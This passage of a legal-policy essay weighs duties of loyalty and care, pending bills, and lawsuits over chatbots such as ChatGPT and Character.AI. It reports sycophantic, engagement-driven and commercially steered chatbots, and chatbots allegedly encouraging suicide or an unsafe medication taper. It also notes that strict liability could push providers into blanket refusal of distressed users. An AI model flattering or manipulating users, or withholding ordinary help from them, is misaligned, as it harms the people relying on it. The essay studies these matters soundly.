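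This means that a company that wanted to make a long-flattering assistant blunter would have to answer to users who liked it as it was, even though many people want fiduciary duties because chatbots flatter their users. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o is an easy case, since it restored a model people had been using days earlier. If the flattering version had been in use for two years, acting in good faith might have meant keeping it as an option.

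### Why a conflict is a breach even if nobody is hurt

If a provider that profits from long conversations discovers that its assistant keeps people up at night and trains it to stop, users are better off. On Lange's account, however, the provider is still in breach of its duty of loyalty, because it still profits from long conversations, still controls the features that prolong them, and will face the same temptation in its next decision.

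Such a strict rule suits chatbots because users can hardly audit them. A commercial bias might appear only as a slight tilt across millions of answers, each of which looks helpful to the user who reads it. A user who had to prove that the tilt had harmed her would nearly always fail.

Lange sets out three remedies, to be tried in order. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, which means keeping the commercial interest but preventing it from influencing decisions that affect users. For instance, it might separate the staff responsible for retention from the staff who design the assistant's behaviour, and let outsiders review the training. If it cannot do that either, the company must cease the conflicted activity.

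The last remedy is a real possibility for conversational AI. A regulator can cap or ban a financial adviser's commission because it is separate from her advice. But Lange argues that in commercial assistants the engagement metric is closely tied to the company's training target, and that current methods struggle to separate them. A company that cannot separate them would have to stop optimising for engagement. Its shareholders might not allow that, which is a large objection to the whole approach.

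Lange is somewhat unclear about how strict the duty is. In one passage, Lange treats the conflict itself as the breach, but in another allows companies to weigh commercial factors and forbids acting on them only where that "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". Meta's unprompted messages would probably pass the looser test, since almost any engaging feature benefits someone. Only the strict version resembles *Keech v Sandford* and would change how companies behave.

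### Can friendly design promise what the terms of service deny?

The case rests mostly on the claim that designing an assistant to seem caring amounts to an undertaking. Companies can reply that they made no such undertaking and that their terms of service say so. Farahany, quoted on TeachPrivacy, objects to tools that "function as health authorities while claiming they are not one".

Lange answers that fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking made through conduct even if a contract disavows it. Marks similarly argues that boilerplate should not defeat the duty, because a company that cultivates the trust people place in a fiduciary while disclaiming a fiduciary's responsibility engages in the opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent.

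There is also a respectable case against making providers fiduciaries. The American legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel hold that fiduciary duties are default contract terms, which the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained over them. On that view, a clear enough clause should be able to replace them. Lange mentions the dispute and leaves it open. The UK Supreme Court's car-loan decision is a more immediate obstacle, at least in Britain. If a car dealer does not promise loyalty by offering to look for the most suitable finance, it is hard to see how a provider could promise it by giving its chatbot a sympathetic tone.

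The usual disclaimers are weaker than they look. "This is not medical advice" warns a user about the assistant's competence but not about who pays for its recommendations, so she can believe the warning and still suppose that the assistant is on her side. If a company prominently displayed a notice at the top of the chat reading "we earn more if you borrow from this lender", it could fairly say that nobody should have mistaken it for a disinterested adviser. The same words deep in the terms of service would do much less to change what a reasonable user understood.

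The argument from design therefore seems strongest for products that companies sell as carers or advisers, such as Replika. It is weaker for general assistants. Two of the three factors Lange uses to measure an undertaking, the disclosure a system invites and the length of use it is designed for, are at least as much evidence of reliance as of an undertaking. An email provider also invites people to store years of private correspondence, but few users would say it had promised to put their interests first. If the argument depends on reliance, Lange has returned to the idea, which the UK Supreme Court rejected, that trust can create a fiduciary relationship.

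That would not necessarily defeat the theory. Lange offers it as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a basis for individual lawsuits, and a company can owe its users a duty that no court will enforce. But those who want a legal duty need either more receptive judges or a statute.

### Judges, a statute or a design principle

Marks would start with the courts rather than wait for legislation. Common-law courts have long decided from the facts whether a new relationship is fiduciary, and Marks thinks they can do the same for AI. American courts may be more receptive than British ones if Solove is right that the list of fiduciary relationships is open. But a court can act only when somebody sues, and the woman in the loan case does not know about the fee.

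Genasci Smith, Wu and King doubt that judges would impose the duty. Their policy brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, *Designing Loyalty* (2026), starts from the law of agency, under which one person acts for another. They note that agency law requires the represented person to control the agent's actions directly, and users do not control AI companies in that way. This is a problem for arguments based on agency law, but less so for Marks, who relies on the broader practice of finding fiduciary relationships from the facts.

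The brief concludes that Congress should create the duty by statute. Its model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which governs private pensions in the United States and makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer that manages its workers' pension plan must be loyal to them in that role, but can still bargain hard over their wages. Genasci Smith and colleagues would likewise bind AI companies only when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks rather than just answering questions) acts with authority that a user has delegated to it. They would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist.

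Within that scope, the companies that develop and deploy the agent would have four obligations:

- They would disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- They would make sure that the agent did not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests, for example by booking an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews.
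- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to something else.
- They would obtain her approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure, the first item on the list, is enough, because a user may never see the options that an agent passed over. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can also buy from other retailers' websites. The company does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect what it recommends.

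Tying the duty to a task makes loyalty easier to define, since the task indicates which of the user's interests are at stake, but it also leaves out a lot of conversational AI. In the loan case, the provider would have owed the woman loyalty under this proposal if the assistant had filled in her loan application. Because the assistant only answered her question by recommending the loan, the provider might owe her nothing, although the fee could distort the recommendation just as badly.

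Erickson would also cover the recommendation, by treating fiduciary duty as a design principle as well as a legal standard. An assistant with a conflict of interest should disclose it, perhaps at the top of the message, or the company should eliminate the conflict. If the conflict is serious enough, the assistant should decline to answer and explain why. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its ownership, finances or political incentives. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, might therefore tell anyone who asks about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral.

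The principle does not make the assistant paternalistic. In Erickson's account, a loyal assistant could tell an adult about vaping or gambling and mention the risks, as a sensible adviser would. It would ask users about their privacy preferences at the start of a conversation instead of leaving them to search through settings.

Designers could adopt much of this now, but nothing requires their employers to let them. Erickson acknowledges that loyalty may reduce engagement at first but hopes it will eventually earn trust. The farewell experiments give some reason to doubt this, since a company that gave up the curiosity hook might get little reward from its customers.

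### The bills

American legislators have tried at least three times to write a duty of loyalty into law. None of the proposals has been enacted, but they show what form the idea takes when drafted as legislation.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. An agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a one-page summary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) covers software a user has authorised to act for her on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The agent may not manage her affairs in any way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It may not use her data for advertising or profiling, and it must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

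Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive the duties, and a term that contradicts them does not count in deciding what the user could reasonably expect. This is stricter than ordinary trust law, which lets a fully informed beneficiary consent to a conflict of interest.

In other respects the draft is looser than fiduciary law. It forbids a benefit only if the user suffers a detriment, so a secret fee on the best available loan might be lawful. The clause also refers to benefits to the "agent", which the draft defines as software, so a court would have to read it generously to cover a referral fee paid to the company. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes their violations to the provider when they form a pattern or practice.

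Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee and noted that it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. Like the Stanford proposal, the bill would not help someone who only asked her assistant for advice.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Chatbot Licensing Act* (2025), which Senator Burgin filed as Senate Bill 624 in March 2025, combines licensing for health chatbots with a general duty of loyalty. It would bar companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests", a phrase very close to Richards and Hartzog's. The bill also sets out seven narrower duties. One forbids designs that influence users towards results against their best interests,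 which would cover steering a woman in debt towards a bad loan. Another applies to chatbots that offer companionship or imitate human company in long conversations, and requires companies to put users' psychological well-being above engagement and retention.

The bill defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention" to the company. This definition identifies which interests count but gives a judge little help in deciding what would serve them. The enforcement provisions are more concrete. An injured person could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and could not sign away that right. The bill would also require companies to set out their obligations in their terms of service, which they now use to deny responsibility.

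SB 624 has not advanced. It was still in committee a year after Burgin filed it, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). Public Citizen's legislation tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, still listed it as "introduced" on 20 May 2026. It was the only one of the dozens of state bills in the tracker labelled "Duty of Loyalty". By then Burgin had filed another bill with the same short title, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Chatbot Licensing Act* (2026), which went to the Senate rules committee on 4 May. Senator Batch also proposed a duty of loyalty for chatbots in an amendment to an unrelated bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 301* (2026), but the chamber tabled the amendment.

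Virginia's Senate Bill 796 came closer to becoming law, but lost its loyalty clause in the process. The January 2026 version, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026), required operators of widely used chatbots to maintain "a duty of loyalty to the user" in five ways. They had to detect and reduce emotional dependence, show crisis information to users in acute distress, and prevent the chatbot from falsely claiming to be human. They also could not build features that help children hide their use from their parents or that make the chatbot put the interests of the operator, the developer or a third party ahead of those of "the minor user".

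So the clause closest to a trustee's duty of loyalty protected only children. The woman in the loan case would have been entitled to a crisis message, but not to a recommendation free of the lender's influence. The other four duties are mostly precautions against foreseeable harm, which a legislator could impose without mentioning loyalty.

On 11 February, a Senate committee proposed a much bolder version of the Virginia General Assembly bill, under which a company with at least 500,000 monthly users "owes a duty of loyalty to each user", including adults. Such a company could not put its interests in material conflict with a user's to her detriment, or build features designed to prioritise revenue, engagement or retention at the expense of her well-being. A daily-use target that shaped the assistant's design could well have broken that rule.

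Five days later the Senate rejected the committee's version and agreed to a substitute from the bill's sponsor, Senator Durant, according to the vote list on PolicyRisk. The substitute, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026), kept the precautions about dependence, crises and chatbots posing as human, but dropped the duty of loyalty. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 1 on 17 February, and that a House committee postponed it to the next session on 2 March.

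The delay may have had little to do with the bill's merits. The House was postponing several AI bills at the time, and the Virginia public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported that Delegate Maldonado worried about the "potential targeting of Virginia" by the federal government, after the White House had warned Utah over a similar bill. But the bill had lost its duty of loyalty before it reached the House, and the near-unanimous Senate vote suggests that legislators find specific precautions much easier to support than such a duty.

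### What loyalty requires in the loan case

Under a strict duty, the provider should eliminate the conflict by refusing referral fees from lenders or passing them on to the woman. Charging every lender the same fee would remove the provider's reason to favour one of them, but she asked whether she should borrow at all, and the provider would still gain if she did.

The provider's other option is to get her informed consent. Before she relied on the answer, the assistant would have to tell her who pays the provider, roughly how much, and that the provider earns nothing if she decides against borrowing. Erickson and Genasci Smith and colleagues would both start with this kind of disclosure, though neither would accept it as an excuse for steering her towards a bad loan.

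The daily-use target needs a different remedy, because a user cannot sensibly consent to a pressure that affects every answer in ways she can't see. The provider could stop judging the assistant's designers by how often people return. If it still used the target for other purposes, such as planning server capacity, it would have to keep it out of decisions about how the assistant talks. A loyal design would also allow the assistant to tell a tired user that the loan can wait until morning, without trying to prolong the conversation.

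The provider should use what she has said about her debts and her sleep only to help the assistant answer her, unless she permits another use. It could not, for example, use this information to choose which evening to show her an offer.

If the provider took the fee secretly, the lender might also be liable. Paying an adviser to be disloyal is similar to what the insurance company did in *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), a case Solove cites on TeachPrivacy. An American court held the company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidentiality.

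A user would have to discover the fee before she could sue over it. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to achieve little by themselves because users cannot see the steering and each usually loses too little to make a case worth bringing.

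## The case for a duty of care against foreseeable harm

A provider under a duty of care may not ignore a serious danger to users that it could have foreseen and reduced at reasonable cost. It may still keep its referral fees and its daily-use target, make its assistant charming, and charge users for the assistant's companionship.

A duty of care requires less of a provider than a duty of loyalty does, and it has practical advantages for claimants. The general duty of care arises from the danger a company creates, so courts don't have to decide whether a friendly chatbot has promised anything. It is also already law, and families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have been suing for negligence since 2024. They have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. So far, duty looks like the easiest to establish and causation the hardest.

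### Duty without a promise

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleging that the app was responsible for his death.

In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claims for negligence, wrongful death and product liability, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the defendants' alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough, a requirement that doesn't apply to negligence.

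According to the website AI Laws, the court started from the rule that a duty arises whenever someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others. The court reasoned that the defendants had created such a risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This test is much easier to meet than one that requires an undertaking. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that anyone had been careless or that the app had caused the boy's death.

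Other providers will also struggle to call this kind of harm unforeseeable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) converts that to about 1.2 million people.

The duty is less certain when a user harms someone else. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. American courts are generally reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, so this defence is stronger here than it would be in a suit by the family of a user who had told the chatbot that he wanted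 to die.

### Breach and the Hand test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

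B < P × L

Many safeguards reduce a risk without removing it. For those, the comparison is between the safeguard's cost and the expected harm it would prevent.

To take invented numbers, suppose a company's chatbot has one million heavy users, and each faces a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of some grave harm that a court would value at $10 million. The company should expect five cases a year, or $50 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would avert $25 million of that harm, so omitting it is negligent. The safeguard would still be worth its cost if it cut the risk by just over 4%.

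The answer depends on the company's size. A start-up with 20,000 heavy users and the same risk per user should expect $1 million of harm a year. The safeguard would prevent $500,000 of that, so if it still costs $2 million, the start-up may lawfully omit it, even though its users are in as much danger as the larger company's. Teenagers may well move towards chatbots with fewer safeguards, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

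The $2 million also excludes any cost to users. A crude safeguard might shut down harmless conversations about grief, or about a novel in which somebody dies. In the million-user example, the safeguard's net benefit is $23 million, or $23 per user. If the safeguard makes the product worse by more than $23 for the average heavy user, the company is right to leave it out. For some people, the loss could be more serious than inconvenience. Browning cites a study of about a thousand student users of Replika in which 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts.

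American juries usually hear about a "reasonable person" rather than a formula, and nobody knows the true figures for any real chatbot. The formula is mainly useful for identifying the facts the two sides will dispute.

### Agents without intentions

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) gives a more theoretical reason to prefer standards of this kind. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape such rules by using one to communicate in place of a person.

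Ayres and Balkin would close this gap with objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. Courts could also presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin think the right comparison is with a badly designed product, not a careless journalist.

A duty of care would make it easier to bring a claim over the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because an injured user would not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people. She could argue that a careful company would have measured sycophancy before release, especially after its own testers had noticed something odd. One more evaluation costs little, so the burden of precaution (B) is small.

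It will often be harder to say what a careful company should have done. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how little developers know about why a model chooses one word over another. A claimant therefore can't point to a faulty line of code. But a company can take many precautions without understanding the model's inner workings, such as testing how the model responds to people in crisis, monitoring long conversations and delaying a release.

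Claimants will look for evidence of breach in company files. According to another National Law Review commentary, they are likely to demand internal safety evaluations and records of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. This could discourage companies from studying their products' dangers, since each study might later be used against them in court. Negligence law partly counters this incentive, because companies can also be liable for dangers they should have known about.

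### Why causation is hard to prove

In the million-user example, five people come to grave harm in a year without the safeguard. The safeguard would have protected two or three of them, but nobody can tell which. A claimant normally has to show that she would more likely than not have escaped harm if the defendant had taken care. On these statistics, each of the five had exactly a 50% chance of escaping harm with the safeguard, which isn't enough. The company could therefore have been negligent towards all five without owing any of them damages. If the safeguard had cut the risk by 60%, all five might win, although it would have saved only three.

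So families need evidence about the individual, which is especially hard to get after a suicide because the person who could best explain the decision is dead. Illness, bullying, debt or a break-up may also have contributed. Despair may lead people to a chatbot, so a long, dark conversation can be a symptom of despair as well as a cause. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users helps families show that harm was foreseeable, but it also makes causation harder to prove, because many of those users were presumably suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

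The law also presents an obstacle, because courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions, notably for hospitals and jails that knew a person in their custody was at risk. English courts have gone further. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident at work. Families suing a chatbot company can argue that if the company had a duty to take precautions for suicidal users, a user's suicide cannot excuse its failure to take them, because suicide is what the precautions were meant to prevent.

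They also have a written record, which is rare in such cases. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and KQED interviewed his family for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026). According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that he had asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. A transcript can prove or disprove these allegations, but it can't prove what he would have done if the conversation had ended.

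Causation should be easier to prove when the alleged harm is physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A neurologist could testify about how such a schedule affects a patient, but the court would still have to decide whether the woman followed it because of ChatGPT.

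### What the courts have decided so far

The courts have decided very little. Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury considered whether they had been careless or whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. The legal scholar Eric Goldman had warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like Conway's might give claimants "false hope".

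Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *Raine v. OpenAI* was the first case of its kind against the company and is still pending.

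In February 2026, a California court grouped *Raine* with eleven similar cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" affected people's mental health. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Focal News counted 33 coordinated suits by December.

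OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. This distinction matters much more for strict liability, which usually applies only to products, than for negligence, because service providers must also take reasonable care.

Another case, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the case continue because parallel state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. The ruling was procedural and did not settle what part ChatGPT played in the deaths.

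Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Calvert (2026) suggested in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that the complaint would be a model for others. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

The eight suits rest on consumer protection law, according to the Associated Press report *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). They mainly allege that the company claimed without basis that a harmful product was safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

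Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

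A state that sues over a misleading safety claim does not usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing for the families to prove. But the state's case is then about what OpenAI told the public, and a company could respond to a deception claim by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 13 October 2026, the day before the eight states sued OpenAI, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Earlier that year it had agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). After the lawsuits began, it had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

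It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the company's failure. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company attributed its collapse to high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property.

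The bankruptcy exposes a weakness in relying on damages. A Chapter 11 filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid injury claims usually have to share what is left with other creditors. The threat of damages does little to deter a start-up that expects to run out of money before any judgment. Garcia had also sued Google, which could pay, but many small chatbot companies have no such partner.

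### Precautions before anyone is hurt

On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the bankruptcy in calling on Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their products for child safety and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests.

The group does not trust voluntary promises, and says that large AI companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found in October that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks a compulsory risk assessment would probably have caught this failure before release, which is plausible because an outside organisation found it by testing the finished product.

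California has gone further than Congress. A 2025 law, SB 243, already requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Senator Padilla's SB 1119 would add a much fuller duty towards children. The state Senate passed it 39–0, and it came before an Assembly committee on 1 July 2026. The committee's analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026) describes these main obligations:

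- Companies would assess the risks their chatbot's design poses to children, using evidence from actual use, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- Independent auditors would check them every year and report to the state's attorney general.
- Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.
- Children who suffered actual harm could sue for damages.

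Several of these provisions address problems with ordinary negligence law. A prosecutor could seek penalties without proving that a chatbot caused a death, and a company could no longer protect itself by declining to study its product. But the audit reports would be confidential, so parents choosing an app could not read them.

Business groups called SB 1119 overly prescriptive, and one representing start-ups complained of disproportionate costs. In the Hand example, a small company could skip the safeguard because its cost was disproportionate, but SB 1119 would still require the company to complete the assessment and the audit. The bill also sets default time limits and bans particular chatbot behaviours, which goes well beyond requiring reasonable care.

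### Adults in need

These proposals protect minors, but some adults are just as dependent on a chatbot. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues treat care as one of the values that make a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate, along with benefit, flourishing and autonomy. They worry about assistants that harm users directly, and about companies that let people become dependent on a product without adequately committing to their needs.

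On that view, careful providers would also think about how they withdraw a product. Character.AI has said it will wind down its platform if it can't complete a sale, which would take away companions that some users have talked to for years. A court applying ordinary negligence law would be very unlikely to award damages for that loss, even if the users' grief is real.

The Oxford legal scholar Hong Wu looks in European law for a duty that would fit such cases. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that the EU's existing rules deal poorly with emotional dependency and with vulnerability that develops during use, because they protect individual rights and regulate products. A user may be well when she downloads an app and in serious trouble six months later, long after any pre-sale check on the product.

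Wu proposes a "relational" duty of care for companion chatbots that begins when a user is in serious need. Wu does not think the chatbots owe their users a doctor's duty of care. The relational duty would fall mainly on the company operating the app, but other companies in the supply chain would carry part of it. Courts and regulators would apply it by interpreting existing fundamental rights and product safety standards.

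Unlike the duty in Lange's theory, Wu's doesn't depend on the company's undertaking, so a company that had promised nothing could still owe care to a user in crisis. But it would have to notice the crisis, which probably means analysing private conversations for signs of distress. The duty could therefore give companies a reason to watch users more closely, and users who knew this might confide less.

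### The fee that hurts nobody

The woman in the loan case is an adult who faces a financial risk, and negligence law protects her much less well than someone with a physical injury because courts are slow to award damages for purely financial loss. The main exception is for bad advice from someone who has taken responsibility for it, which the House of Lords recognised in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). So even if the assistant steered her into a ruinous loan, she might have to argue that the provider had accepted responsibility for its advice. That is easier than proving a promise of loyalty, but it raises some of the same difficulties.

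Now suppose the loan is only slightly worse than the alternative. She borrows $5,000 over three years at 12% when another lender would have charged 11%, and the provider collects a secret $200 fee. The loan costs her about $86 extra. To recover it, she would have to discover the fee and show that a careful provider's assistant would have sent her to the cheaper lender. If 100,000 people borrowed on the same terms, they would lose about $8.6 million and the provider would collect $20 million, but hardly any would have a claim worth bringing.

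If the recommended loan is the best on the market, the loss (L) in Hand's formula is zero, so no precaution is worth paying for and the provider can keep the $200.

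## The case for product liability and bans on named features

If a chatbot recommends the best loan on the market and its provider secretly collects a fee for it, the provider breaches no duty of care. A duty of loyalty would forbid the fee, but only once a judge or legislature had made the provider a fiduciary. Some consumer groups want a more direct approach, in which the law would treat chatbots as products, make providers pay for the injuries their chatbots cause, and ban harmful features by name. Companies would know in advance what they may not build, and injured users would not have to prove that anyone had promised them anything or been careless.

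American legislators have adopted bans on named features much faster than product liability. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, while bills to make providers strictly liable have stayed in committee in New Jersey and Illinois.

### Bottles, mushrooms and chatbots

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defect in its product causes, however careful it was. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of a California waitress who could not show what the company had done wrong. She won because the court let the jury infer carelessness, but Justice Roger Traynor argued that the company should be liable even if it had been careful. He wrote that a manufacturer can anticipate some dangers and guard against them, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost over its customers. California's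 highest court adopted strict liability in 1963, and most other states followed.

Traynor's reasoning applies quite well to conversational AI, since a provider is better placed than its users to anticipate a model's dangers and insure against them. It is less clear that a chatbot counts as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine looks more like the encyclopedia than the bottle. When Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI proceed, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression.

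The line between design and content is easy to draw for a missing age check. Sycophancy is harder to classify because developers produce it through training, which involves design decisions, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that the core error of a liability bill there was calling AI systems "products", and that the state's fraud and negligence laws already hold bad actors to account. But a legislature can define products to include software, as the European Union has done in its revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants must still prove a defect, though a court may presume one if it seems likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

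### Liability despite all reasonable care

The main American proposal is *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model text for legislators drafted for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Under it, a provider would be liable for any injury it caused a user through its chatbot, even if it had "exercised all reasonable care" in design and distribution. The proposal compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire and an airbag that fails in a crash.

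The model bill is stricter than the law on airbags. Someone who blames an airbag's design must show that the design was defective, which in many American states means showing that a safer one was feasible. That test is close to Learned Hand's comparison of costs and risks, so "strict" liability for a bad design often resembles negligence. The bill's liability section doesn't mention defects. A judge might still require one, because the same section declares chatbots to be products for the purposes of product liability actions. Read literally, though, the section makes providers pay for injuries their chatbots cause even if no safer chatbot was possible.

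In the Hand example, which uses invented figures, the large provider could halve $50 million of expected harm with a $2 million safeguard. If its chatbot causes all of that harm, the provider buys the safeguard under negligence law and owes nothing for the remaining $25 million. Under strict liability it still buys the safeguard but also pays the $25 million, so its total cost is $27 for each of its million heavy users.

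Under strict liability, the start-up in that example still would not buy the safeguard, because it costs more than the injuries it would prevent. But the start-up would now owe $1 million a year, or $50 for each of its 20,000 heavy users. If those users would not pay that much more for the product, the start-up would have to close. Strict liability therefore has more effect on which chatbots stay on the market than on which precautions companies take. It also rewards a company for inventing a safeguard that no court would have thought to require.

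The model bill would make causation somewhat easier for families to prove. They would have to show only that the chatbot caused the injury, not that a precaution would have prevented it, although proving that a chatbot caused a suicide may be nearly as hard.

Strict liability also makes a company pay for the harm it causes without crediting it for the harm it prevents. If a chatbot talked six people out of suicide in a year and drove five others to it, the provider would pay for five deaths. Its cheapest response might be to end any conversation in which a user sounded unhappy. For a similar reason, many American courts don't hold the makers of useful but unavoidably risky drugs strictly liable for their design if they make the drugs properly and warn of the risks. The model bill has no such exception.

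### Limits on the use of chat logs

The bill's privacy rules are more precise. Even with a user's consent, a provider could not use a chat log to decide whether to show her an advertisement, choose what to advertise or tailor the advertisement. This would end the topic-based advertising that OpenAI now runs in ChatGPT.

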